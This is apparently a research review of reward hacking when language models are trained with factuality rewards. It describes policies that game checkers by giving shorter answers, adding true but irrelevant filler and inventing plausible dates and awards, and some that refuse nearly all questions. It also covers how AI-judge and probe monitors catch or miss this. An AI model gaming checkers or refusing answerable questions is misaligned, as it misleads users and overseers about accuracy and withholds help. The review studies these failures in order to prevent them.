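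A variant of the binary reward led to behavior closer to semantic hacking. The researchers had the same checker rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of giving a yes or no, and the policy learned to exploit the checker's bias toward certain styles. A checker that has the evidence can still reward style if it can give partial credit. The researchers did not measure jargon in any of these runs.

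### How the policy learns to say less

With an all-or-nothing reward, each extra claim makes an answer more likely to fail. If each claim has a 98% chance of passing, independently of the others, an answer with 5 claims passes 90% of the time, one with 20 passes 67% of the time and one with 50 only 36%. Chen, Asai and colleagues penalized the policy for moving away from the starting model. When they set the penalty's weight to 0.001, the policy exploited the reward by giving overly short answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. Their main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe value seems to depend on the model.

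A stricter version of the reward did more damage. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 only if a judge found every sentence supported, so an answer could fail for lack of evidence as well as for a contradiction. They also had language models list the key points an answer to each question should cover. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Key points covered | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing wins |
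|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% |
| Support only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 11% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 31% | 42% | 19.9 | 21% |
| Support, key points and relevance | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 29% |
| Key points only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 38% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered fewer key points and the model became worse at creative writing. Key-point coverage fell even more in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, from 36% to 16%. Rewarding key points alone had the opposite effect, making answers longer and less supported, much as the medical rubrics did. Combining the two rewards improved both measures, but the share of fully supported answers rose by only 6 percentage points.

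These results show that the claim that a binary reward leaves other skills intact does not always hold. Both teams trained Qwen3-4B, but only the stricter reward clearly harmed other skills. That reward treated missing evidence as failure, which may explain the harm, but the training questions and other settings also differed.

Rewards that give explicit credit for "I don't know" can push the policy further towards refusing to answer. *KARL* (2026) explains why this happens with GRPO. On a hard question, a group of eight answers may contain seven wrong ones and one refusal. If a refusal earns any more than a wrong answer, it gets a large positive advantage, however small the difference. If only correct answers earn a reward, the policy stops refusing and guesses instead.

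KnowRL, another training method, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. With a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt earns on average

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

The expected reward for answering is more than 1, the reward for declining, only if the probability of being right, $p$, exceeds two thirds, so a policy with a 60% chance of being right earns more by declining. When Amatya and colleagues retrained KnowRL, four early runs ended with the model refusing 97–100% of questions. In a run that included the method's preparatory stage and used the published learning rate, the model refused only 0.2%.

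### Which gains other researchers could reproduce

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality methods in their original set-ups. They call the Meta method FactGRPO.

| Method | Measure | Published result | Reproduced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in precision on biographies | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| FLAME | Preferred to the standard model | 51% | 38% |
| FactAlign, retrained | Change in F1@100 | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
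| KnowRL, released model | Accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, without its search stage | Average gain in precision | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |

None of the five reproduced in full. FLAME made answers more accurate but also less helpful, a drawback the original paper had not found. FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points, but the retrained one didn't, probably because the team left out part of the training data. KnowRL's gain is real only in a narrow sense, because the released model refused 93% of the 500 questions and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

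The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and tested the results in the same way. No method significantly beat the untrained model on any of the four question sets, with two exceptions that appeared only after irrelevant claims were filtered out. One was FAITH, whose answers were about one word long. The other was FactGRPO, which gained 0.017 in F1@K on biographies. FactGRPO's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fell from 42% to 23%.

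This is weak evidence against the methods themselves, because the team ran each one only once on the common tests and trained small add-on weights instead of the whole model. The team also trained FactGRPO for only 11% of its published number of steps. But the comparison shows that the gains depend on details that a developer could easily get wrong.

In *Only Say What You Know*, a second group trained models with the graded reward and with the binary reward. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 (out of 100) on F1@K with either reward. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B hardly changed, although Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported large gains for both models. The two rewards were within a point of each other on all four models in the paper's main results, so the advantage of the binary reward may be specific to the original set-up.

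The same researchers got better results by using the checker's verdicts to write training examples instead of as a reward. They labelled each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, had GPT-5 remove the unreliable content from the answer, and trained the model to imitate the result. The model has less opportunity to exploit the checker because the examples are fixed before training. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71.8 on VeriScore, but VeriScore had also supplied the labels, so the test was not fully independent.

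### True but irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues use the term "filler" for claims that are true but don't address the question. Filler appeared in about two fifths of the long answers from every method except FAITH, whose answers were too short to contain much. On biographies, the other methods produced filler in 178 to 223 answers out of 490.

Filler raises the FactGRPO reward because the main term counts every supported claim. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The answer scored 0.93 for factuality and 0 for relevance. That run omitted the relevance term, but including it would have made little difference because it contributes at most 0.1. In a rerun with the full reward, the reward still rose with the number of filler claims.

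It is less clear that training caused the filler. FactGRPO's answers contained filler in 36% of biographies, the bottom of the range for methods that wrote long answers. The training run may have been too short for the policy to exploit the weakness. The count is also too high because the automatic filter labels many relevant claims as irrelevant.

Accurate filler can sound professional without answering the question. For example, a policy that can't determine whether a drug suits a patient could describe the drug's class correctly instead. The answer would score high on factual precision, but the patient would learn nothing about whether to take the drug. Checking whether the answer covers the question's key points would reveal the omission.

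Some developers have changed the reward to discourage padding. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, warns that a simple penalty on the share of false claims encourages reward hacking in long answers. The model's training reward assigns weights to claims to limit the effect of redundancy, and the size of the penalty depends on how well the answer performs the medical task.

### When detail outweighs accuracy

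Training with a factuality reward can also produce more false claims if another reward term outweighs it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write one-paragraph biographies of famous people. The reward added three scores between 0 and 1: the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, the number of claims divided by 15 (capped at 1), and an AI judge's rating of quality. In the version designed to be exploitable, the score for number of claims counted double.

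The detail score counts false claims as well as true ones. With the double weight, going from 5 claims to 15 therefore adds 1.33 points, while losing all accuracy subtracts at most 1 point.

The researchers also tried two monitors, an AI judge and a probe, that penalised or discarded suspicious answers. The probe is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. The table shows averages over ten runs, except for the untrained model. The numbers of claims come from the detail scores, which count at most 15 claims per answer.

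| Training | Claims per biography | Share supported | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 23% | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 5.6 | 49% | 0.54 |
| Detail counted double | 14.4 | 11% | 0.39 |
| Double detail, basic judge | 14.0 | 9% | 0.33 |
| Double detail, improved judge | 6.0 | 32% | 0.55 |
| Double detail, improved probe | 13.2 | 11% | 0.37 |

Training with equal weights doubled the share of supported claims compared with the untrained model, but doubling the weight of detail halved it. The policy learned to add exact dates, institutions and award years that were plausible but often wrong. These details make an answer look well researched, as jargon can. The true shares are probably somewhat higher than the table shows, because the checker used only the beginning of each Wikipedia article.

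The basic judge did not help. The improved version used a stronger model, flagged answers more readily and came with easier training questions. It prevented most of the false detail, but accuracy was still well below the level reached by changing the reward to use equal weights.

Even the balanced reward has the same weakness. With equal weights, the hallucinating model's total score is 1.46, compared with 1.40 for the model trained on those weights. In 200 training steps, that model had not learned to raise its reward by inventing facts.

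The reward also penalized text below a college reading level, as measured by a formula based on word and sentence length. The researchers added this penalty because early policies had written extremely simple sentences. The penalty disappears at grade 15, but the exploiting policies often reached grades of 25 to 30 or more. Nobody counted technical terms or removed the penalty to test whether it contributed to the false claims.

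### Keeping a second checker out of training

After a policy has trained against a checker, a high score from that checker could mean that the policy's answers are accurate or that it has learned what the checker accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone isn't enough to tell which. They assume a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The record contains the questions, the answers and the checker's verdicts, which would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Any alarm based only on this record would therefore go off equally often in both cases.

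For example, the share of accepted answers could rise from 60% to 80% while the share of correct ones falls from 50% to 40%. More data from the same checker would not reveal the fall. Detecting it requires some information about correctness from another source, such as a reviewer who knows that angiotensin II raises blood pressure. Moya and colleagues also used such audits to correct training. In their language-model experiment, correctness had fallen as reward rose, and the correction reversed that fall.

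The remedy is to keep a second checker out of training and use it only to test checkpoints. Suppose precision rises from 70% to 90% when measured with the training checker, but only from 70% to 74% when measured with the second. Most of the apparent gain is then specific to the training checker.

The best evidence for this approach comes from experiments with a trusted outside measure. In Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric experiments, a panel of judges and a separate medical benchmark revealed a decline that the training reward had hidden. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), an exact checker scored every answer while a policy trained against flawed checkers. Checkers that accepted too much did damage, but errors that left the ranking of answers unchanged were harmless. VeriScore's tendency to reject true claims may therefore be less dangerous than the binary reward's acceptance of anything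 the evidence doesn't contradict.

A second checker helps only if its mistakes differ from the first checker's. In a coding task, Wong and colleagues found that the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy, while three judges not used in training lost 30–34%. Replacing one general language model with another may therefore provide little independence. The second checker should also split answers into claims differently and use different sources, such as medical reference works if the first relies on web search.

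The result of a fact-check can depend on the source used. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against web search, FactGRPO's precision was slightly lower than the untrained model's, but when they used Wikipedia, it was significantly higher. The second source doesn't settle which result is right, but the disagreement is a good reason for a developer to have people examine the claims on which the two sources differ.

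Developers can also make a second checker's scores less reliable by using it to choose checkpoints, since this is a form of best-of-n selection. If 20 checkpoints are equally accurate and each measurement has a random error of about 2 points, the highest-scoring one will appear almost 4 points better than average. A final test therefore needs new questions, and ideally a checker that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint.

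No study has tested whether a second checker catches semantic hacking. Two checkers could both accept the same false mechanism because its keywords appear in real sources. Human reviewers can look for such errors in random samples of the claims that the training checker accepted at an early and a late checkpoint. If the false share of those claims rises from 3% to 10%, the policy has probably learned to exploit the checker. Detecting this rise takes about 190 independent claims from each checkpoint, by the usual sample-size formula.
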